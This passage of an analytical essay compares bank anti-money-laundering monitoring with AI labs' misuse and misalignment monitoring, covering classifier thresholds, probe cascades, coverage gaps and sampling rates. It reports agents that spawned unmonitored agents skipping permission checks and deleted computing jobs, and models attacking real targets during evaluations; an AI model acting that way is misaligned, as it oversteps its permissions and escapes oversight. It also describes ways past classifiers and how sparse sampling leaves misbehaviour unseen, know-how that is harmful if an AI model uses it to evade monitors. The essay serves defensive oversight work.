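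The lab then needs enough harmless tasks. Let α be its budget for false alarms and δ the risk it accepts of exceeding that budget without knowing it. The strictest threshold the data can support is the highest score among m harmless tasks. That threshold is too low only if all m tasks happened to score below the point that a share α of harmless tasks would exceed. The probability of this is (1 − α)^m, the same expression as for a bank's clean sample below the line. Requiring it to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives:

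m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 10% budget needs at least 29 independent harmless tasks, and a 5% budget needs at least 59. A 0.05% budget, about the rate at which Anthropic's latest published system refuses requests, needs at least 5,990.

These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and a threshold set with so few examples can be stricter than the budget requires. On the high-stakes prompts, Gao had 69 harmless examples and had to use the highest score among them as the threshold for the 5% budget. The activation probe's false-positive rate on the test was about 1%, so it missed detections that the budget would have allowed. With 372 examples in another test, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score. A third test had only 23, too few even for a 10% budget, so the monitor never fired and its false-positive rate of zero was meaningless. Gao recorded this as an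 abstention, but on an ordinary dashboard it could be mistaken for a perfect result, much as HSBC's dead scenarios were mistaken for working ones.

A lab with millions of exchanges a day can easily collect 5,990. Making sure they are independent is harder, since a hundred conversations with one customer provide much less information than a hundred with different customers. The lab also needs to check that the exchanges are harmless. Random traffic is nearly all harmless, but a single harmful exchange could have the highest score in the sample and raise the threshold to that score. Reviewers can prevent this by reading only the few exchanges with the highest scores. No sample size can guarantee that next month's traffic will resemble this month's.

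### A first stage that escalates

A lab can relax these tight budgets for a monitor that uses little compute if the monitor's alerts only trigger a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built such a cascade to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's researchers have designed a similar one for Gemini.

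Anthropic's earlier system used two text monitors, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Attackers got past them by scattering a question through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that made sense only alongside the question. The researchers replaced both monitors with an "exchange classifier", a text monitor that reads each part of the answer together with the input. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more to run.

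They then put a smaller text monitor in front of it that uses about a third as much compute. The smaller monitor reads every exchange and passes on about 10%. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, more than three-quarters of it in the first stage. Replacing the small text monitor with a probe removes most of this remaining compute. In the production version, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a text monitor.

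| System | What it reads | Passed to second stage | Computing cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output monitors | Text | – | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Text | – | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Text | About 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production cascade | Activations, then text | About 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The table also explains why two published versions of *Constitutional Classifiers++* report different figures. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives a refusal rate of 0.036% and a 5.4-fold saving, which are the results for the two-stage cascade without a probe. The full paper gives a refusal rate of 0.05% and a 40-fold saving, which are the results for the production cascade. Both savings are relative to the exchange classifier.

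Out of a million requests, the production probe escalates about 55,000, and the system refuses about 500. If the probe refused requests by itself at the same threshold, it would refuse more than a hundred times as many. Escalating a request takes only some computation, so the lab can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly everything harmful and let the second stage clear the harmless requests that were escalated.

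The low threshold is essential because the text monitor only checks exchanges that the probe flags. If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the text monitor catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. A lab could check the probe's catch rate by also sending the text monitor a random sample of exchanges that scored below the threshold. This would be an automated form of below-the-line testing that costs little to run.

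The probe keeps a say after it has escalated an exchange, because the system combines the two monitors' totals before turning them into a score:

final total = 0.55 × probe's total + 0.45 × text monitor's total

Using the probe with the text monitor works better than using the text monitor alone because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text monitor's scores than two text monitors' scores agreed with each other.

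Repeated checks are also a problem for the probe, because it updates its score at every token and a single high value can interrupt a harmless answer. In training, the researchers averaged its totals over 16 tokens at a time. They also weighted the penalty for errors towards the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange drew a large penalty. Removing either measure made the probe worse at stopping attacks at the same refusal rate.

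Anthropic's 2025 version of the system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which the paper contrasts with the new figure of 0.05%. The probe clearly made the system cheaper to run, but it accounts for little of the drop in refusals. When the researchers tested their implementation of the older two-monitor design, it refused only 0.073%, and both later systems without a probe refused less than the production cascade does.

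It may have improved security too. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production cascade and found one serious vulnerability, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe. With so few found, chance could easily explain the difference.

The refusal rates come from real traffic, which makes them more informative than most test results. For the production cascade, the researchers ran the system on a month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act on them. But the 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as mistakes, and nobody can calculate the system's detection rate from it.

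### One broad probe or many readable rules

Anthropic's probe uses one score for a wide range of weapons requests, so a reviewer can't tell from the score why an alert was raised. Two projects from 2026 aim to make activation monitors as readable as a bank's scenarios.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) divides misuse into 23 elements, such as "threaten", "build trust" and "payment tools". A small neural network detects which elements are present from the model's activations, and written rules combine them with AND, OR and NOT. The phishing rule fires if the model is creating content and the conversation also contains personal information, an instruction to click on or enter something, or an instruction to provide something.

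A reader can find faults in this rule without running it. For example, a genuine email asking employees to click on a link and update their home addresses would satisfy it. The rule for election propaganda is even broader, because it fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, even for a school essay. A company could rewrite either rule in a minute without retraining anything, if the elements the new rule needed already existed.

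On test conversations with the open model Mistral-7B, the phishing rule caught 95% of the phishing and flagged almost none of 500 harmless conversations on similar subjects. An ordinary classifier trained on activations from whole categories of misuse flagged 35% of the harmless ones. Across all nine categories, the classifier's false-positive rate averaged 7%, while GAVEL's rounded to zero.

That comparison probably makes the rules look better than they should. The only training data the paper lists for the ordinary classifier is 9,000 malicious dialogues, whereas developers normally train a probe on harmless examples too. GAVEL also did much worse on everyday material. When Rozenfeld and colleagues ran it on UltraChat, a collection of general conversations with a chatbot, it flagged 8.8% of them. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 88,000 alerts. One likely reason is that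 a rule's elements can usually appear anywhere in a conversation, so a long and varied one can contain them all by chance.

The other project, *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026), shortens the rules and finds their elements automatically. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features, many of which people can describe in words. A program then searches for a very short logical formula over these features. For sorting support requests between a company's IT and human resources departments, for example, it found "feature A or feature B", which was more accurate than a probe that used all 16,384 features of one layer.

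Across 24 tasks with Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, the formulas used 3.8 features on average and were right 80.49% of the time, compared with 83.84% for the best conventional probe. They did well on tasks that depend on which subjects or feelings appear in a text, such as spotting spam. On tasks that depend on how two statements relate, they trailed the full-feature probe by 5.58 points. Recognizing much misuse also depends on how statements relate. For example, whether a request for exploit code is legitimate can depend on how the target named in one message relates to the permission claimed in another.

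The formulas may also be less readable than they look, because another AI system writes the feature descriptions and some are vague or wrong. Spanioli and David did not test whether people understand the formulas better than a list of a probe's most important features, and they used standard benchmarks rather than live traffic. They report accuracy, not how much a formula catches under a tight limit on false alarms, so their results can't be compared with Anthropic's. A true-or-false formula also has no score to adjust, so it is hard to loosen or tighten slightly.

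A lab that replaced one broad probe with a library of narrow rules would again face the problem of repeated checks. If each of 1,000 rules wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless exchanges, independently of the others, 63% of harmless exchanges would set off at least one rule. Someone would also have to test all 1,000 rules, and HSBC had more thresholds than it could test. Computing power is no obstacle, since Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their monitors at once while keeping at least 97% of the model's normal speed.

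On current evidence, a broad probe is better for screening all traffic. Readable rules are more useful once an exchange has been escalated, when a reviewer needs a reason for the alert, or where a company wants to enforce its own policy and changes it often.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting. Let h be the harm from letting a dangerous request through, c the cost of blocking a harmless one, and q the probability that a given request is dangerous. Blocking is the better choice when q × h is greater than (1 − q) × c, which means when:

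q > c / (c + h)

If missing a dangerous request does 99 times as much harm as blocking an innocent one, the lab should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. This policy is correct even though nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold will be innocent.

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed example of such a policy for Claude Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers that guard the model as smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests and outputs. It says they run on inputs and outputs, like text monitors, and doesn't mention activations. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

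| Category | Examples | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, exporting stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
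| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates | Allow, though some requests get blocked by mistake |

These categories serve the same purpose as a bank's risk assessment and scenario descriptions. The second category is the most awkward because Anthropic distinguishes a hired tester from a criminal by who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and a classifier that reads only the exchange can't verify either.

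The third category contains most of what Anthropic calls the "safety margin", meaning requests that it believes are probably harmless but blocks anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Opus 4.8 took over the blocked cyber requests, so many users still got an answer. This lowers c in the formula, which justifies a lower threshold.

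The margin still caused false alarms. SC Media reported that security researchers had found the model blocking harmless work, and quoted Anthropic's admission that its guardrails were "still stricter than would be ideal". Later in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

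In biology, Anthropic began with an even wider margin and blocked almost every question. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff then narrowed the margin by rewriting the rules for what the classifier should allow, asking experts to comment, producing new training data from the revised rules and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

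Raising the threshold would also have reduced that number, but it would have let through more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic instead tried to make the classifier better at distinguishing harmless biology from dangerous requests by describing the harmless kind in more detail, much as a bank might rewrite a crude scenario instead of just changing its limits. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research but gives no detection rate, so outsiders can see that false alarms fell but can't tell whether misses rose.

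Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, a later version with stronger cyber abilities. The model's updated safeguards still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

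## Traffic the monitor never sees

A monitor's coverage is the share of traffic that reaches it. Coverage is separate from accuracy, because even a perfectly accurate monitor can't detect anything on a channel that isn't connected to it.

Take the monitor from the first section's table, which checks 1,000 exchanges and catches 15 of the 20 harmful ones. Now add a second channel that carries another 1,000 exchanges, also with 20 harmful ones, and never reaches the monitor. The monitor still catches 15, but out of 40:

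share of all harmful items caught = share of harmful items that reach the monitor × detection rate

The monitor covers 50% of the harmful traffic and catches 75% of what it covers, so it catches 37.5% overall. A perfect monitor would raise that to 50%, while connecting the second channel to the existing monitor would raise it to 75%.

The monitor's dashboard would show the same number of alerts, the same precision and the same detection rate in tests with or without the second channel. Below-the-line testing wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it samples items with low scores and the missing items have no scores.

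The formula counts harmful items rather than all traffic because gaps in coverage are rarely random. A monitor that sees 99% of traffic may still miss most of the harm if offenders concentrate in the other 1%.

### TD Bank's unmonitored trillions

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper AML programme. It agreed to pay $1.8 billion. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

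FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how payments at TD Bank went unmonitored. FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that receives banks' suspicious activity reports. When TD installed its monitoring system in 2008, it used some of the vendor's off-the-shelf scenarios without considering whether they suited its products. The system identified payments by transaction codes, and it lacked the codes for 98% of domestic ACH payments, the electronic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills. It also missed nearly all checks and about half of funds transfers. FinCEN puts the unmonitored share of the affected payment types, not of the bank's total volume, at over 80%.

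Some of the bank's staff knew that the system did not monitor domestic ACH payments. In 2012 AML employees proposed a monitoring scenario for them, and a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 found "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic payments. Later assessments wrongly listed ACH as covered, because the system monitored international ACH payments, a small part of the total. The bank never tested which types of payment the system covered, so the error stayed in its assessments until 2024.

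TD learned the full size of the gap because it was replacing its monitoring software. In the summer of 2023, a consultant warned that the new system would raise many more alerts, partly because it would monitor checks and more kinds of wire transfer. Over a test period of five and a half months, it would have monitored roughly $1 trillion more in wires than the old system. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives received at least four presentations comparing the two systems. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many AML staff to handle the projected volume, but it began to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gap.

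According to FinCEN, TD failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions totaling about $1.5 billion. One customer, supposedly a heating and air-conditioning company with annual sales of at most $500,000, moved more than $3.5 million in nine months. Its spending included hundreds of air tickets and visa services, which FinCEN considers clear warning signs of human trafficking. TD filed a late report after law enforcement prompted it. Better coverage would have given the bank a chance to catch such cases, though a monitor also misses some in the traffic it sees.

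A channel can also count as covered when the monitor has almost no chance of raising an alert on it. TD monitored payments through Zelle, a service for sending money to other people, by adding them to scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenario for incoming money raised an alert only if at least two transfers totalled $10,000 or more within five business days. Zelle's limits were $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so one sender could reach the threshold only by using a whole month's allowance in a week. TD expected fewer than ten alerts a month, yet it cited these scenarios to a regulator as examples of its Zelle monitoring.

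Other payments reached the system with the wrong destination country. In June 2023, the country field for about 7% of outgoing international wires read "US", so scenarios for high-risk countries did not cover them. TD believed the fault might have existed for ten years. Counting the payments received would not have revealed it.

### Broken data feeds at Metro Bank and Commonwealth Bank

TD's managers left whole categories of payment out of monitoring, but at Britain's Metro Bank a programming error caused the gap. In November 2024 the FCA fined Metro Bank £16,675,200 for failing to adequately monitor more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion, between June 2016 and December 2020.

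Metro's monitoring system drew on a separate database that held a nearly live copy of the bank's core records. According to the FCA's final notice (2024), this database had to supply customer, account and transaction records. Because of a fault in the code that handled time stamps, the monitor never received payments made on the day an account opened, or any later payments made before the bank updated the account's record. If the café owner had opened her account and paid in $9,000 the same morning, her next three deposits could have gone unmonitored as well.

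*Metro Bank*, by the law firm Hickman and Rose, attributes more than 46 million of the missed transactions to this error. It adds that criminals are at least as likely as other customers to open an account and use it the same day. The error therefore hid activity that a bank would especially want to see.

Junior staff warned in 2017 and 2018 that some data were not reaching the monitor, but Metro Bank did not identify the fault until 17 April 2019, almost three years after the system started, when it was testing an upgrade to its core records. Until December 2020, Metro had no consistent way to check that all relevant transactions were reaching the monitor, according to the law firm CMS's *FCA: Final Notice: Metro Bank plc*.

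Commonwealth Bank of Australia had separate gaps in its cash reporting and its automated monitoring at about the same time. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more, and between 2012 and 2015 Commonwealth Bank failed to report 53,506 of them on time. The bank had given deposits made at machines that accept and count cash a new transaction code, but had not added that code to the program that produced the reports. Its automated monitoring also did not work as intended on 778,370 accounts for some or all of a three-year period. In 2018 the bank agreed to pay A$700 million after AUSTRAC, the country's financial-crime regulator, took it to court.

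### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

An AI lab has many channels too. Customers reach its models through apps and programming interfaces, employees use them for research, and contractors produce training data by talking to them. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic disclosed that it had left the contractor channel unprotected.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block bioweapons requests in May 2025, but did not run the classifiers on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside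 vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors had screening too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing went to reviewers. Anthropic's original classifiers for this purpose were text monitors, but the same setting could have suppressed a probe's output just as completely.

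Neither the monitor's records nor the company's own risk assessment revealed the gap. Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now rates the risk at that time as "low" rather than "very low".

In April 2026 an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had exploited another flaw in the same platforms to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

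### What the retrospective review could show

The flags were lost, but Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations. It prompted another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in every message people had sent during the affected period. This was a text monitor running up to eleven months late. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
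|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming by contractors | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

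This evidence is weakest for the red-teamers. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That attacker's transcripts would be among the group of 378, of which staff read only 30. By the previous section's formula for clean samples, 30 clean transcripts show with 95% confidence only that misuse made up less than about 10% of the group, which could still be more than 30 transcripts. Even reading all 378 might not show whether any were misuse, because red-teamers are paid to write what an attacker would write.

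The review also depended on Sonnet 5's own detection rate, which staff can't measure from the flagged transcripts alone. They would have to read a random sample of the transcripts Sonnet 5 didn't flag, and when harmful transcripts are very rare, even a large sample might contain none.

Anthropic also relied on the conversations being mostly short. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning was that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the same document, disputes this because someone who already has most of the necessary skills may be stuck on one or two problems that a single conversation could solve. Both arguments are plausible, and the review can't settle the question because it found no real attacker to study.

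The review is still better evidence than most of the banks could offer at first, because Anthropic had kept the raw conversations and could search them again with a newer model. But the review could not undo answers people had already received. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Monitoring only a sample

Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. A probe uses little enough compute to run on all traffic, but a text monitor that is itself a large language model does not, so a lab may run it only on a random sample. Anthropic does this when it monitors its staff's use of Claude for misbehaviour by the model. Its monitors read text, including the model's written reasoning, after the fact.

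Anthropic's Risk Report gives the sampling rates, which thezvi quotes. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the output of models that reason at length before answering. It covers all such output from the most common agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model carry out tasks with tools, and 5% of other output of this kind that shows signs of tool use. Claude Opus 4.8 reads prompts as well as outputs, but less often:

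| Internal traffic read by Opus 4.8 | Share sampled |
|---|---|
| Potentially impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | 25% |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic | A further 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything the Opus 4.6 monitor flags | 100% |

Anthropic leaves some non-coding uses out of its monitoring, though it logs most of them. A second stage filters the alerts, and researchers read about 50 sequences of actions a week.

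The formula for repeated checks in the previous section also applies to sampling. If a lab samples each item independently at a rate s, the chance that the monitor sees at least one of k harmful items is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Sampling rate | 1 harmful item | 10 harmful items | 100 harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
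| 25% | 25% | 94.4% | Almost 100% |

If the monitor reads 0.2% of traffic, a model would have to misbehave about 350 times for the monitor to have an even chance of reading at least one instance, and about 1,500 times for a 95% chance. If the monitor recognises only half of the harmful items it reads, the effective rate is 0.1%, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful items falls from 18.1% to 9.5%. According to thezvi, the second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the correct alerts.

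The chance of seeing a harmful step also depends on whether steps are sampled independently. If a lab samples whole tasks instead of single tool calls, the monitor sees either all of a task's 100 harmful steps or none of them, and the chance that it sees any is only 0.2%. Sampling single calls makes it more likely that the monitor sees a harmful step, but it may then lack the context to recognise the harm.

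A small sample works well for measuring common behaviour. If 1% of a million tool calls broke a rule, a 0.2% sample would contain about 20 of the violations, enough to show that the problem existed and roughly how large it was. But a sample that small is likely to miss rare events, which labs fear most.

In 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real targets during cybersecurity evaluations. rud.is reports that all the incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk were in traffic sampled at 0.2%. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A low sampling rate makes such a delay likely, but it may not have been the cause, since a monitor could have processed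 the right transcript and failed to flag it.

Anthropic did not monitor some of its internal traffic. It neither logged nor monitored one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other unmonitored agents that skipped permission checks. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm it.

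On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### Controls that find gaps

TD Bank learned the extent of its gap while replacing its monitoring system, and Metro found its fault while testing an upgrade to its core records. Anthropic's filters for removing unsuitable material from training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models before staff noticed while investigating a new model's behaviour. All three firms made these discoveries during other work, so a firm that wants to find gaps sooner has to look for them deliberately.

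The first control is an inventory of every source of traffic and the monitors that should cover it. The firm needs to compile it from something other than the monitor's records, because those list only the sources already connected. A lab could start from the servers that run its models, since every request has to pass through them, and trace each request back to an app, a contractor platform or an employee. Anthropic's February assessment omitted the contractor platforms, so even a careful check of the channels it listed would not have found the problem.

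The next control is reconciliation, which compares the number of items sent with the number scored. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, suggests that an independent service issue a receipt for each task before it runs. An automated check can then match the receipts with the monitor's records. The service has to be independent because a flag like Anthropic's could otherwise delete both the receipt and the monitor's record.

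A lab has to compare the number of requests served and scored for each source and type of account, because totals can hide a gap. If it serves a million requests and scores 998,000, the 0.2% shortfall may look like ordinary technical failure. But if the 2,000 missing requests all come from accounts opened that day, the monitor has the same fault as Metro's and receives nothing from new customers. The lab also has to compare some of the contents, or it will miss errors like TD's mislabelled wires.

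Staff can check the whole monitoring path at once by planting an invented request that should certainly raise an alert and seeing whether it does. The request has to travel the same route as real traffic, under the same settings. Tests sent from an ordinary customer's account or fed straight into the classifier would have passed throughout Anthropic's eleven-month gap. Only a test from a contractor's account would have failed, possibly on the first day. New York's Part 504 rule requires banks to run similar end-to-end tests of their monitoring.

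An alarm that goes off when alerts stop arriving works without planting anything. Sonnet 5's 1,197 high-risk flags over eleven months come to between three and four a day. If working classifiers had flagged the same transcripts at random times, a week without alerts would have been almost impossible. Real alerts arrive in bursts, particularly during red-teaming, so some weeks without alerts would be normal, but not eleven months. The firm needs a separate alarm for each channel, because steady alerts from customer traffic can hide a lack of alerts from contractor traffic. It also needs an estimate of how many alerts to expect. TD's domestic ACH payments had never produced alerts, so an alarm that compared the channel with its own past would not have gone off.

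Such checks are of little use if nobody has to act on them. Metro's junior staff noticed the missing data, and TD's executives saw the size of their gap in repeated presentations. A failed check should go to somebody with the authority to fix the feed or to restrict the channel until the feed works.

Exemptions need particular care because firms often have good reasons for them. Red-teamers can't do their job if a classifier blocks every prompt, but they don't need to be exempt from logging. The same commentary recommends separate settings for blocking and logging, so that turning off the first doesn't turn off the second.

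Each exemption should also have an expiry date, after which it ends unless a named person renews it. If an exemption ends too early, the person whose work it interrupts will soon complain, but nobody has the same reason to complain if it lasts too long. In 2011 TD's managers "paused" a scenario for large cash deposits into business accounts. It stayed off for at least a decade, which caused the bank to miss more than 150 alerts about one group of customers. In 2013 TD switched off two scenarios for accounts that collect cash in one region and pay it out in another, intending to fix a data problem. One was still off seven or eight years later, despite requests to turn it back on.

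## How many alerts people can review

TD Bank compared its old monitoring system with the replacement and estimated that the extra alerts would need almost three times as many staff. Any firm that closes a gap in coverage or lowers a threshold faces the same problem, because people have to review what the monitor flags. The amount of work depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

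*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this problem for software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. One of its examples is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than ill people test positive. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result.

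The same reasoning gives the precision of any monitor, whether it reads activations, text or payments. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of N items, bN are harmful, and the monitor flags bdN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − b)fN of those. When the harmful alerts are divided by all alerts, N cancels:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

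In an invented example, a lab handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which one in a million, or 100, are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the rest, which is about the share of requests that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ cascade refused. Each day the monitor raises 90 true alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.2%.

Catching every harmful exchange would raise precision only from 0.18% to 0.20%, while halving the false-positive rate would double it from 0.18% to 0.36%. When harm is very rare, precision is close to bd/f. For half the alerts to be correct, the lab could flag no more than about one in 1.1 million harmless exchanges. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is "the limiting factor" for an intrusion detector.

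An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each alert and works seven hours a day can review 28 alerts a day. The lab would need about 1,800 analysts to read every alert. Suppose it adds a second monitor that filters the first one's alerts, keeping 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alerts and 500 false ones, a precision of 14%, and about 21 analysts can read them all. To have 21 analysts at work every day of the week, the lab would need to employ about 29 working five days each, before allowing for holidays.

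The second monitor also discards nine harmful exchanges that the first one caught. Even if it wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary traffic, it will probably keep more than 1% of the false alerts, because these are harmless exchanges that resembled harmful ones closely enough for the first monitor to flag them. If it kept 10% of the false alerts, the lab would need about 180 analysts.

### What became of 16 million bank alerts

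Banks have worked with numbers like these for years. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reports a 2018 survey by this trade association of large US banks. According to American Banker, 19 major banks took part. Their alerts and reports for 2017 shrank at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | – |
| Suspicious activity reports filed | Over 640,000 | 4% |
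| Reports that law enforcement followed up | About 26,000 | 4% |

The last row is an extrapolation. Only some banks recorded whether the authorities followed up with questions, and the median among them was 4% of reports. If that held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The ratio of reports to alerts, also 4%, isn't quite the alerts' precision, because a report can cover several alerts or start with a tip from a cashier.

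Sixteen million alerts a year is about 64,000 per working day, more than the invented lab's 50,000. The banks had over 14,000 people working on compliance with anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules, and spent about $2.4 billion a year on it. Not all of those people reviewed alerts, but the total suggests that a lab that sends every alert to a person could plausibly need 1,800 analysts.

It also suggests that 15 minutes covers only a first look. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a later Bank Policy Institute survey, which found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each report they file, against FinCEN's official estimate of 1.98 hours. If each of the lab's 81 true alerts took 21.41 hours, they would occupy about 250 analysts, while the 500 false ones would occupy 18. Better precision therefore shifts work from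 dismissing false alarms to investigating real ones.

The institute, like the Wolfsberg Group, represents banks that pay for the reports, so its figures are not neutral. The government's newer figures also come from an interested party. FinCEN reported that 90% of the law enforcement officials it surveyed valued the data. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that people who receive free information will always say they value it, and that the survey contains nothing of substance about how they use it. FinCEN also reported that authorised users searched its database 63.9 million times in a year, but that count doesn't show how many searches helped a case.

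Law enforcement agencies oppose having fewer reports. When GAO asked them about an industry proposal to double the sums at which banks must report, they were generally concerned about losing the information. The change would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% and cash reports by 65% in 2018.

### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

U.S. Bank managed its workload by limiting the number of alerts. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how, from at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set its monitoring software to produce a certain number of alerts each month. It ran 22 scenarios and capped the six that raised the most alerts. In 2012, it had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. One employee wrote in internal notes that the number of alerts they worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

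Capping the number of alerts from a scenario can hide an increase in suspicious customers. With a fixed threshold, alerts roughly double when the number of suspicious customers doubles, so somebody notices. If the bank instead caps the scenario at 500 alerts a month, the total stays at 500 and the bank doesn't investigate the least suspicious half of the customers it otherwise would have.

Since 2007, U.S. Bank had run below-the-line tests, which review transactions that fall just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed in these tests over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. Redhead's interviewees put the figure for ordinary automated alerts at 2 to 10%. The bank was therefore setting aside alerts that were several times more likely to lead to a report than the ones most banks investigate.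 Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests showed an ongoing problem.

Some of the alerts that the system did raise also went unread. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that over 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, had triggered alerts and the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

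Managers had been told about the shortage. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and projected that alerts would rise by 47%. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps.

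The bank later searched its records for what the suppressed alerts would have found. The search covered mainly six-month periods in 2013 and 2014 and led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. The caps had been in place for at least five years, so the full number of missed reports was probably much higher.

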